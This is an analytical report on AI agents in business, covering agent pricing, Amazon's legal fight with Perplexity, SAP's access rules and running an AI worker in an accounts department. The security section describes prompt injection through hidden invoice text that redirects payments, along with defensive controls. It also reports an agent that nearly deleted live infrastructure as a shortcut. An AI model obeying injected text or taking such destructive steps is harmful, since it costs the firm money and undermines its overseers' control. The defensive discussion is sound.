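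Business software sellers can charge for the agents' work itself. ServiceNow deducts credits for each action an outside agent takes, and customers use the same credits to pay for its own AI features. Josh Bersin's *ServiceNow Bets Big on Enterprise AI With Vision of Managing Everything* (2026) repeats a journalist's description of this as a "tollgate for agents". Customers may object to paying fees on procedures they built themselves. As in the seat-pricing example, the fees also may not restore a seller's profit.

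Altman used Uber as a precedent for the new business models he expects. According to TBPN Digest, he argued that Uber made sense only once the iPhone let people order a car from wherever they were. Agents would similarly make possible some large businesses that nobody can run today.

The iPhone comparison works for new demand but is less reassuring about who controls the customer relationship. On the iPhone, customers order rides in Uber's own app, whereas with an AI assistant they order through the assistant instead. Apple also doesn't charge its usual App Store commission on car rides, but the owner of an AI assistant may charge one.

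It may also be too early for the comparison. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that OpenAI has shut down Atlas, its web browser, which would have been a natural place for agents to use other companies' sites. Altman still calls it the best browser there was, and says OpenAI needed the staff elsewhere. But *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a late-October interview, still summarises him as saying that businesses must adapt as personal agents replace web forms and mobile apps.

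Small companies could charge agents more easily with a common way to do it. Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* reports a prediction from an earlier talk that the internet will get a new layer in which agents use each other's tools, with identification and payment built in. An agent that only clicks through a website can buy a product but pays nothing for the visit itself.

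### Shops, banks and small businesses

Agents can use the websites of organisations that don't sell software. In OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra looks for a pediatrician and an apartment, arranges an appointment at a driving-licence office and shops for low-carb snacks. OpenAI chose the examples, but none of them requires the clinic or landlord to have planned for agents.

The available numbers don't show how often people use agents this way. Panchbhai cites a forecast from the research firm IDC that the number of active agents will grow from 28.6 million in 2025 to more than 2.2 billion by 2030. In April, Salesforce reported that the number of custom agents on Slack had grown 300 percent since January, but it didn't give a starting number. Both figures count agents, most of which may never buy anything. Testing Altman's claim for shops would require a good measure of the share of purchases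 that agents make. Until there is one, the case for shops rests on what agents can do.

Web traffic would be a misleading measure of agents' share of purchases. Suppose people make 95 of every 100 purchases and visit two shops for each, while agents make the other five and visit 20 shops for each. Agents would then account for 100 of the 290 visits, or about 34 percent of the traffic, but only 5 percent of the purchases. Traffic could also understate agents' share, because an agent that uses a customer's own browser can look like the customer.

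Some shops welcome AI assistants. Since the summer, merchants that use Salesforce have been able to put their product catalogues into ChatGPT. Others resist, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops on its site. Agents are less of a threat to a shop with unusual products than to one that makes much of its money from advertisements and impulse purchases, because an agent with a shopping list doesn't browse other products.

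Banks have more reason to be careful, because they have to know who authorised a payment and may be unable to reverse a transfer to the wrong person. *OSWorld 2.0* includes an imitation banking site, so researchers already test agents on banking tasks. But banks will probably let agents read balances long before they let them move large sums, and they have good reason to prefer an API or MCP tool that can allow the first and block the second.

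A small business may become an API company without doing anything itself. If the company that sells a dental practice its booking software adds an MCP server, patients' agents can start finding free appointments that evening. The practice loses very little, because it earns its money from treating patients, not from website visits. It might also fill more cancelled slots, but a new problem would be agents that book with three dentists and cancel two at the last minute. A plumber who takes jobs only by phone has no website for an agent to use, though an agent that speaks well enough could call.

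## Can a company keep AI agents out?

Altman said, in a borrowed phrase, that companies are API companies "whether they want to be or not". A company that doesn't want to be one can block agents technically, forbid them by contract or go to court. Sellers of business software have a good chance of enforcing a refusal, because their customers have signed contracts and log in through accounts the seller controls. Public websites have much weaker tools, and in August 2026 a US appeals court took one of the strongest away from Amazon, at least for now.

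### Technical blocks

The simplest block is a file called robots.txt, in which a website lists the automated visitors it doesn't want. By November 2025, according to Modern Retail (2025), Amazon had taken steps against crawlers (programs that fetch web pages) from Meta, Google, Perplexity and OpenAI. It then added to its list the agent that ChatGPT uses to look up live information for users' questions. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that these rules aren't legally binding and that a crawler can ignore them. OpenAI's economists estimated that its agents helped answer around 50 million shopping questions a day, and a shop that successfully blocks them may be missing from the answers.

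A website can also check the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or other program sends to identify itself. This check also works only if the string is truthful. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the Amazon case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise its shopping agent.

That leaves detecting agents by their behaviour, such as how fast they click. Suppose a shop gets a million visits a day, 20,000 of them from agents. Its detector blocks 90 percent of the agents but also, wrongly, 1 percent of the people. Each day it blocks 18,000 agents and 9,800 people, so more than a third of the visitors it turns away are human, and some of the blocked agents were trying to place orders. A more lenient detector would block fewer people but let more agents through.

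Developers can also adapt their agents to get around barriers. Amazon put up a barrier against Perplexity's agent on 19 August 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got around it.

### Amazon's complaint against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet. The browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow such products in its store. The complaint alleges that a Perplexity executive replied that Comet wasn't "agentic", although Perplexity's marketing described it that way.

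Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025. On 31 October, its lawyer accused Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) of using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites. Amazon sued in November, arguing that Perplexity's trespass was no less unlawful for involving "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats "bullying" and presented the dispute as one about customers' freedom to choose their own assistant.

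Amazon has a reasonable case for wanting to know who is using its site. It argues that shopping agents should respect a store's decision not to take part, just as food-delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. But Amazon has a financial reason to prefer human visitors. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue last year at $68 billion, around a tenth of its total revenue. Perplexity hinted at this motive when it complained of "the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards" shoppers with, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

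Amazon based its claims on two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 and a similar Californian law, the CDAFA. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity

- intentionally accessed a computer,
- did so without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do,
- obtained information from a protected computer by doing so, and
- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

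On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that Chesney thought Amazon's permission was decisive, even if customers had let the Assistant into their own accounts. Stockopedia quotes her as finding "strong evidence" of unlawful access, although Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that she considered the question close.

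The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and from creating or taking over Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Chesney refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask a higher court to suspend it.

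Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, put the injunction on hold on the day it was due to take effect. So the injunction seems never to have kept Comet out of Amazon, although some later articles say it did.

### Why the court held that the user accessed Amazon

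Three judges heard the appeal in Seattle on 11 June and published their decision on 4 August. They cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to the lower court.

Their reasoning depends on how the Assistant works. Suppose a customer asks it to buy a phone charger.

1. The customer's browser asks Amazon's computers for a page and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the customer's computer to Perplexity's.
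3. Perplexity's computers work out the next step, such as clicking "Add to basket", and send back an instruction.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then sends a message to Amazon.

Amazon's computers exchange messages only with the customer's browser, never directly with Perplexity's computers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the clearest account of this arrangement came from a brief supporting Perplexity, EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), and the judges found that it matched both companies' descriptions of their systems.

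The judges then asked what it means to "access" a computer. The Supreme Court had already read the word as entering a computer system, or a particular part of one. The judges held that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's system merely by receiving pictures and sending advice.

The judges rejected the argument that Perplexity had itself accessed Amazon through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person and considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced, so they concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon with its help.

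This is the weakest step in the argument. If the Assistant is only a tool, it can't itself be guilty of hacking, but it could still be either the customer's tool or Perplexity's. The legal definition of "whoever" includes companies such as Perplexity. The customer gives the order and owns the computer that contacts Amazon, which suggests that the tool is the customer's. At the hearing, however, Judge Eric Tung had suggested that the user could be seen as giving Perplexity a key, with Perplexity then going in. The Assistant resembles both a friend who tells a shopper over the phone which aisle to visit, without entering the shop, and a friend who borrows the shopper's membership card and goes in.

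Earlier cases supported different conclusions. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit had held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. But the court mostly discussed permission and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a lower court had found that a browser extension did not access Meta's computers when it collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant does much more than that extension, but the judges thought the similarity in how the messages travelled was decisive.

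The judges had two further reasons for caution. First, the CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts resolve doubts about the meaning of such laws in the defendant's favour. Second, if Perplexity had violated the CFAA with its customers' help, the customers might also be guilty of a crime for using a shopping assistant, and the judges didn't think Congress had meant that when it passed a law against hacking.

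The claim under California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but it still applies to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, and the judges had decided that person was the customer.

Before granting an injunction, a judge must also weigh the harm to each side. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. The judges found the evidence for this weak and Amazon's security concerns unconvincing. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes their view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

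### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling is narrower than many headlines suggested. The judges were reviewing an order made before trial, so they decided only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking laws. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that they did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation, because they did not need to.

They also left open several other kinds of claim. Wilson Sonsini lists trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's property, which can include a computer), tortious interference (wrongly disrupting someone else's contract or business) and a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. The copyright law could matter a great deal if Perplexity did get past Amazon's barrier in a day.

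The result might also be different for another agent. The judges suggested that a developer might count as accessing a website if it had more control over the agent, or if its computers contacted the website directly. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision. In comments added to the same article, the law professor Eric Goldman worries about this "undefined and currently invisible line" and expects inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits while courts work out where it is.

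The legal line could disadvantage the agents that Altman describes. An agent that keeps working while its user's laptop is closed has to run on other computers, usually ones that its developer owns or rents, and those computers contact the website. Comet's design therefore gives it more legal protection than a more independent AI worker has, even if both buy the same charger.

The ruling also did not give agents a right to enter. Amazon can still block the Assistant whenever it detects it. The ruling only makes it harder for Amazon to get a court's help when the block fails.

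On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger group of the court's judges, according to FindLaw (2026), and on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, this time relying on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers worked. If the accusation concerns how those servers communicate with Amazon's, and if Amazon can prove it, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

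### Meta's Muse is a different kind of agent

The day before it filed that complaint, Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, which can make purchases. Amazon had asked Meta to leave its shop out of Muse, and Meta had refused. People who sent Muse to Amazon then saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

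Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, collects account data and seems to store customers' login details. It also objects that Muse skips the personalised parts of Amazon's pages, so customers see products that don't reflect their past purchases. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see people's passwords or payment details because it uses them from secure storage. Both companies could be right about the passwords, since Meta can store a password without showing it to the AI model.

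Muse runs on Meta's cloud computers instead of the customer's own. This probably makes it easier to block, because its requests come from a data centre rather than from millions of homes. The fact that helped Perplexity most in court was that its browser runs on the customer's computer, and Meta cannot say the same of Muse. Meta could still argue that its customers direct Muse and are therefore the ones who access Amazon. But if Amazon sues Meta under the anti-hacking laws, Amazon may have a better case than it had against Perplexity.

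TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon is so large that most of its customers will presumably keep shopping there without an agent. A small shop that blocked the most popular agents would be more likely to lose sales to shops that allowed them.

### How much a contract can do

The Ninth Circuit judges wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service with its users. This approach worked for LinkedIn in an earlier dispute with hiQ, a data company that collected information from public LinkedIn profiles. The same appeals court held that collecting public data did not count as access "without authorization" under the CFAA, but a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting the data and using fake profiles. The dispute ended in 2022 with $500,000 in damages for LinkedIn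 and a permanent ban.

But hiQ had itself broken the agreement. When someone shops through the Assistant, the clearest agreement is between Amazon and its customer, and Amazon has little to gain from suing a customer. Advertising brings in roughly $10 of every $100 Amazon earns, so by a very crude estimate, a customer who buys a $30 charger without seeing an advertisement costs Amazon about $3. Amazon could close the customer's account instead, but it would lose all their later purchases. It would much rather hold Perplexity responsible. To sue Perplexity for breach of contract, Amazon has to show that Perplexity also agreed to its terms. Otherwise it needs another kind of claim, such as tortious interference.

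Goldman sees problems with either outcome. If every website could forbid visitors by contract, people would risk legal trouble for ordinary browsing unless they checked each site's terms first. But Amazon had clearly said it didn't want these agents, and a website needs some legal right to refuse visitors to defend itself against attackers. Goldman expects website owners to claim a broader right than they need.

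A company has even weaker legal grounds for keeping agents off a website that anyone can read without an account. Visitors may not have agreed to any terms, or may have only ignored a link to them at the bottom of the page. The hiQ decision makes it hard to use the CFAA against someone who reads public pages, at least in the western states.

### SAP and customers who have signed

SAP, the German business-software company, is in a much better position to refuse. In April 2026 it published an API policy that restricts how outside agents may use its systems and provides approved routes for those it allows. It began enforcing the policy in June. Salesforce and ServiceNow, by contrast, were inviting other companies' agents in.

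SAP knows who its customers are and has contracts with them, so it can hold a customer responsible for an agent the customer connects, even if another company built it. A manufacturer that keeps its accounts and orders in SAP is also unlikely to use a disguised agent, because that would risk its relationship with a supplier it can't easily replace.

SAP gives three reasons for the restrictions: the load that agents put on its systems, security, and protection of its know-how. Agents can add a lot of load. If 500 employees each open 40 records a day, the system handles 20,000 requests. Adding 200 agents that each read 2,000 records a day would add 400,000 requests, 20 times as many. Handling them costs money, but that is a better argument for speed limits and usage fees than for deciding whose agents may connect.

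The security argument is stronger, because an approved route limits an agent more tightly than an employee's login does. But it supports safe routes in general, and gives no reason to think an agent from SAP is safer than an equally well-controlled one from somebody else.

The argument about know-how is that SAP's software contains decades of accumulated business rules, and an agent that can explore how it is organised could help a competitor copy them. But the orders, invoices and stock levels in the system belong to the customer. A rule that protects SAP's design can easily make it harder for customers to use their own records with the agent they prefer.

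Charging for the approved routes can also affect which agent a customer buys. Suppose an outside agent costs a customer $100,000 a year and does the same work as SAP's own agent, which costs $130,000. If SAP charges $40,000 a year for the outside agent's access, SAP's agent becomes cheaper by $10,000. The competitor would then lose the sale without being banned, even if the fee reflected SAP's real costs.

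### What competition authorities have done

A company can normally choose whom it deals with. Competition law sometimes limits that freedom when a company is dominant in its market, especially if it shuts out rivals to help its own product. Conduct like the pricing example above might raise this question.

So far this hasn't stopped SAP. In July 2026, Germany's Federal Cartel Office decided not to open proceedings against the company over data access. That decision is not a ruling that SAP's practices are lawful. An authority can decline a case because it has other priorities or because another authority or court is better placed to handle it. A customer or competitor may still be able to bring its own claim.

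A dominant company can get into trouble with competition authorities for excluding other companies' AI from a service where it offers its own. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend WhatsApp terms that would have shut out AI chatbots competing with Meta's own. The order is only a partial precedent because it concerned chatbots reaching people through a messaging app, not agents working inside a company's records.

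### Who can refuse

The table is a rough comparison. A shop like Amazon falls in between because it has a contract with each customer but usually not with the company that makes the customer's agent.

| | Seller of business software | Shop with customer accounts | Public website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical blocks | Strong, because the seller controls accounts and keys | Partial, and weaker if the agent runs on the customer's computer | Weak against an agent that hides |
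| Contract | Strong, because each customer has signed | Partial, because the agent's developer may not have agreed | Weak, because visitors may have agreed to nothing |
| Anti-hacking law | Seldom needed against a customer | Weak for an agent like Comet, unclear for one like Muse | Weak for pages that anyone can read |
| Main cost of refusing | Angry customers and possible competition cases | Lost sales and blocked human customers | Fewer visitors and less visibility in AI answers |

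Altman's phrase "whether they want to be or not" is therefore close to true for a public website, partly true for Amazon, and mostly false for SAP. It fits software companies least well, even though he was answering a question about them. They can refuse agents more effectively than almost anyone else, but a customer who wants to use agents may hold that against them when deciding whether to renew.

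## What must a company change to employ AI workers?

To employ an AI worker safely, a company has to decide what the AI may see and spend, who checks its work, and who answers for its mistakes. Companies already have similar rules for their staff, but those rules work partly because people are slow and hard to fool with a line of hidden text. Official surveys in 2026 found that about a fifth of American firms, and roughly a third of British and German ones, used AI of any kind. Probably only a small minority of firms relied on agents for regular work.

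### An AI worker in the accounts department

Suppose a furniture maker receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month, and its clerks spend eight minutes on each. They compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record, approve it if all three match, and write to the supplier if they don't. The company wants an AI worker to take over this work.

An AI agent needs its own account. Lending it a clerk's login would be the quickest way to start, but the records would then show the clerk approving invoices that the agent had approved, and the company couldn't switch off the agent without locking out the clerk.

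That account should let the AI worker read orders, delivery records and the list of approved suppliers. It doesn't need access to payroll or customer files. It should never be able to change a supplier's bank details, because fraudsters often pose as a supplier that has just changed banks and would target that permission.

The company might let the agent approve invoices of up to $2,000. This alone does little to limit losses, because 50 false invoices for $1,900 each come to $95,000. The company also needs a limit on the total the agent approves each day, and another on what it spends on AI models, in case it retries one unreadable scan all night.

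Someone has to write down what the clerks know, such as that one timber supplier always bills delivery separately and that nobody queries a difference of a few cents. The instructions also have to cover when an AI worker should stop and ask, since agents in the OSWorld 2.0 tests often guessed instead.

Checking all 2,000 invoices at three minutes each would take people 100 hours a month, compared with 267 hours for doing the work themselves. Checking only the 300 invoices above $2,000 and a random 5 percent of the other 1,700 would take about 19 hours. If the agent gets 1 percent of the small invoices wrong, it makes 17 mistakes a month, and the random sample of 85 has a 43 percent chance of including none of them. If a fault raises the error rate to 10 percent, the chance of missing every mistake falls to about one in 8,000. Random checks will therefore quickly reveal a large rise in errors,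 but they will miss most of the occasional mistakes on small invoices.

Many companies don't let the person who approves an invoice also send the payment. The same rule makes sense for agents. But a second agent built on the same model is a weaker check than a second person, because whatever misleads the first agent may well mislead the second.

The accounting system should log which documents the agent opened, what it changed, which instructions applied that day and which model it was running on. If an auditor asks six months later why the company paid one supplier $1,840 twice, the company can then check the log instead of relying on the agent's own explanation, which may be a plausible story it produced afterwards.

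An auditor finds that an AI agent paid the same invoice twice. The supplier had sent it again under a new number, and nobody had told the agent to look for this. If the supplier won't return the money, the company will usually bear the loss, unless its contract with the agent's seller covers it. A named manager at the company has to answer for the agent, as she would for a new clerk, but that is only fair if she can change its limits and switch it off.

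### Why permissions made for people don't suit agents

At the Cisco summit in February, Altman asked how to balance "security and data access versus the utility of all of these models", according to PYMNTS. This is hard because an agent is more useful when it can access more data.

Companies often give staff access to far more than they need, which usually causes no harm because people read slowly. A clerk who can open 40,000 documents and reads 50 a day would take more than three years to read them all. An agent that reads one every two seconds would finish in under a day. Combining permissions that are each harmless can also be dangerous. An agent that can both read supplier contracts and send emails might tell one supplier what another charges.

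Asking a person to approve every step doesn't solve this. If each invoice requires six actions, the agent takes about 570 a day, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than an hour and a half to approve them all. Most people would soon stop reading what they were approving.

Agents also read text written by strangers. A language model receives its instructions and the invoice it is processing as one stretch of text, and unlike a clerk, it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. A fraudster can hide a line in the invoice, in white letters on a white background where a clerk wouldn't see it, telling the agent that the supplier has a new bank account. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

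Filters can catch some of these attacks, but if a filter catches 99 percent of hostile invoices, a fraudster who sends 500 still gets five through. It is safer to assume that an attack will sometimes fool the model and make sure the attacker gains nothing from it. If the payment system pays only into the account on file, and only a person who has phoned the supplier can change that account, the money still goes to the right place even when the agent follows the hidden line.

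Agents can do damage without an attacker. CRN Asia's *Cisco AI Summit 2026* (2026) quotes Matt Garman, chief executive of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, on an incident at the company. Someone writing code gave an agent a task, and the agent was "just about to go delete some infrastructure" because that seemed the fastest way to do it. Other controls prevented the deletion, which would have disrupted live services. Better protection against hostile text would not have helped, because the agent was trying to do what it had been asked.

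Altman's agent did something similar on a smaller scale when it marked all his Slack threads as read. According to CommBank, he said in May that he expected agents to use the same services and data as people, but "via a different channel". A separate channel would let a company restrict its agents without restricting its staff.

### Frontier and its competitors

OpenAI's Frontier platform lets a company set limits like these for its agents. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* that these agents can run other software, such as Salesforce and Workday, so the furniture maker could keep its accounting program.

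OpenAI (2026) modelled its Frontier platform on how companies take on employees. Frontier connects a company's databases and internal tools, so an agent could find the order behind an invoice. Each AI worker has its own identity and explicit permissions, and managers can measure how well it does its job. A company can use agents built by OpenAI, other suppliers or its own programmers.

Frontier's agents also build memories of past work, which should help them handle suppliers that bill in odd ways. But a memory could preserve a false statement from one malicious invoice and affect how the agent treats later invoices.

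OpenAI sends its own staff, called forward deployed engineers, to work alongside the customer's. An engineer might sit with the clerks, learn about the timber supplier's delivery charges, and turn that knowledge into instructions and tests. The engineers also tell OpenAI's researchers how the models need to improve. This helps both sides, but a software company that sees OpenAI as a future competitor might hesitate to explain its business in such detail.

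Frontier started with a small group of customers, including the insurer State Farm. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator* called the product on its own "yet another agent builder and control tower tool". According to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026), OpenAI was stepping up its sales to businesses as rivals gained ground with them.

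AWS sells a competing set of tools called AgentCore, which can restrict what agents do. Cisco sells AI Defense, which SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts* (2026) describes as protecting AI against misuse and data leaks. Altman, Garman and Cisco's Jeetu Patel all told the summit that security or trust was holding companies back, and each had a product to sell for that problem. The products can enforce a $2,000 limit on invoices, but the furniture maker still has to work out the right limit and who may raise it.

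### Cisco's account of Codex as a teammate

Cisco has given one of the more detailed public accounts of an AI worker in a large company. OpenAI (2026) published it in May as a customer story, and Cisco has been a design partner for Codex since its preview, so both companies have an interest in making it sound good. In the account, Ryan Brady, an engineer in Cisco's Splunk group, says Codex helped most once engineers saw it as a teammate rather than a tool.

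Brady describes a practical change in which Codex writes a plan and then follows it, so reviewers can understand both the code and how Codex arrived at it. Codex also works within Cisco's existing review and security rules. Its jobs include fixing defects and making the repetitive changes needed to move programs to a newer version of a web toolkit.

The numbers warrant some caution. *Three Shifts in AI-Driven Labor That CIOs and CEOs Can’t Ignore* (Lopez, 2026) reports that in February Patel expected Codex to have written nearly 100 percent of the code for AI Defense within weeks. In May, OpenAI's account credited Codex with "the majority" of it. Both could be true, but the later claim is weaker. OpenAI's account also says faster builds save more than 1,500 engineering hours a month, roughly the work of nine engineers.

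Software teams were unusually well prepared for AI workers. They already had automatic tests, a history of every change and a colleague to approve each one, and they can usually undo a mistake. The furniture maker can't get a payment back once a fraudster has withdrawn the money. Even if Cisco's description is entirely accurate, an accounts department should expect to move more slowly than a software team.

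### How many companies rely on agents?

Suppose the furniture maker buys AI licences in January. In March it starts a trial in which the agent processes old invoices and the clerks compare its answers with their own. By September the agent handles new invoices, the clerks have moved to other work, and suppliers would go unpaid if the agent stopped working. The company bought AI in January and began using it in March, but did not rely on it until September.

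Most surveys measure whether companies buy or use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of American businesses used it between December and May. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* reports a rise in Britain from 12 to 35 percent since 2023, based on official statistics. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gives 37 percent for Germany, up from 26 percent a year earlier.

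Other sources give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the American figure with a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey and with payments by customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending.

| Businesses covered | What counts as adoption | Share |
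|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees (Census) | Using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| UK businesses with 10 or more employees | Using at least one AI technology | 35% |
| German businesses with 10 or more employees | Using AI technology | 37% |
| US businesses that pay through Ramp | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia (executives) | Actively using AI | 69% |
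| Organisations in 97 countries (McKinsey) | Using AI regularly in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Much of the gap comes from the size of the businesses. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, while the Census Bureau counts a two-person shop and a national bank as one business each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that about 18 percent of American firms used AI. According to its summary, the share was 32 percent when each firm was counted in proportion to its workforce.

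Staff can also use AI even if their employer hasn't adopted it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18 percent of firms with a survey in which about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work. Some of those people work for large firms that have adopted AI, but others presumably use a free chatbot that their employer doesn't know about or doesn't count as adoption.

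Comparisons over time can also mislead. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and started asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only to write advertisements might have answered no in October and yes in December. Still, the growth in Britain and Germany is too large to dismiss. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that a separate British government phone survey of 3,503 businesses, conducted between January and April, found that AI use had doubled from 16 to 32 percent in a year.

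Most of this use is limited. In the American data from Bonney and colleagues, 57 percent of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Sourcing, which deals with suppliers, is among the functions where firms are least likely to use it. Workers mostly use generative AI to write or edit, search for information and analyse documents. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, whereas an AI worker might handle invoices all day.

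None of these figures is for agents alone. Technopolis Group, which helped run the British government's 2025 survey, reports that agents were the least used technology among businesses with AI. Spicy Advisory says about 7 percent of British AI users have agents. If that applies to the 16 percent of businesses that used AI in 2025, about 1 percent of all British businesses had agents. Even if the share of AI users with agents has since tripled and AI use has doubled, the total would be about 7 percent.

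SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports the closest measure of reliance, a 2026 survey of 1,320 small British businesses. In that survey, 21 percent used AI regularly, but only 6 percent had built it into daily work across the business. Many of those 6 percent probably rely on chatbots rather than agents. The evidence is too thin for a precise estimate, but the share of all firms that rely on agents is very likely below 10 percent, and much higher among large software companies. Agents have improved a lot since most of these surveys, so the true figure in December is probably higher than the surveys suggest.

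### Layoffs are a poor measure of adoption

Announced job cuts don't prove that a company relies on AI workers, because companies can blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. At the India summit in February, Altman called this "AI washing". Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that some people were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", though AI was really displacing other jobs. According to Capacity (2026), he expected more real displacement over time.

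Altman has a reason to play down layoffs, because they make his products unpopular, but his point is plausible. A chief executive who hired too many people can present layoffs as progress by mentioning AI.

The opposite error is probably more common, because companies can adopt AI without layoffs. If the furniture maker has ten clerks and two leave each year, it can shrink the team to six in two years by not replacing them. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment over the past three years. Among American firms that use AI, 66 percent use it only to help people with their tasks.

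### Why companies adopt more slowly than AI improves

In an interview released on 23 August, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had expected AI to disrupt the software business soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. "I was wrong about a few things," he said, including how quickly this would happen. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him as saying that the economy "just has so much inertia" and that people "keep buying from the same company". According to The Next Web, he still thought many software businesses were vulnerable to competitors, but doubted that every business would feel that way in 2026.

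Altman used himself as an example. He has Codex, but still pastes text between messaging apps and scrolls through his inbox for the least painful email to open, because part of him believes this is what work is. He also blamed AI companies, saying they had not yet found the product that would change how people use computers.

In May he had explained the same habit differently. He told Commonwealth Bank's chief executive that he couldn't imagine handing his personal messages to an AI anytime soon, because people care about dealing with people. If that is the reason, better products may not change the habit. The furniture maker's oldest supplier may also prefer to argue about a late delivery with a familiar clerk.

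Jez Corden, who wrote the Windows Central article, suspects the problem is that most people don't find AI very useful, not inertia. That is hard to reconcile with AI use doubling in Britain in a year. But his explanation probably fits some businesses. Spicy Advisory reports that about 71 percent of businesses in the British government's survey named a lack of need as a barrier.

Missing information also slows companies down. In Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), a Chinese translation of the Senra interview, Altman says he now feels limited less by the models' intelligence than by how much information they have about him. A company has the same problem when its clerks know its rules but haven't written them down. Even a smarter model can't account for the timber supplier's delivery charges until somebody records them.

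Writing the rules, setting permissions and testing the agent take about as long for a small company as for a large one. Suppose this setup takes 300 hours, and the agent then saves six minutes of staff time per invoice. The furniture maker would save 200 hours a month and recover the setup time in six weeks. A dental practice with 30 invoices a month would save three hours a month and need more than eight years. This may be why very large American firms in information, professional services and finance use AI at rates of 50 to 60 percent, about three times the national figure. The dental practice will probably get an AI worker only when its accounting software vendor does most of the setup once for all its customers.

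## Do companies that adopt AI workers early pull ahead?

Some companies that adopted AI early have gained from it, but nobody has yet shown that waiting a year or two leaves a company permanently behind. Late adopters would be at "a huge disadvantage" only if AI workers brought a large, lasting gain and catching up were slow or expensive. The evidence of a gain is fairly good, but the gain is usually small. The evidence on how long it lasts is mixed, and the best experiment on catching up suggests that doing so can be cheap.

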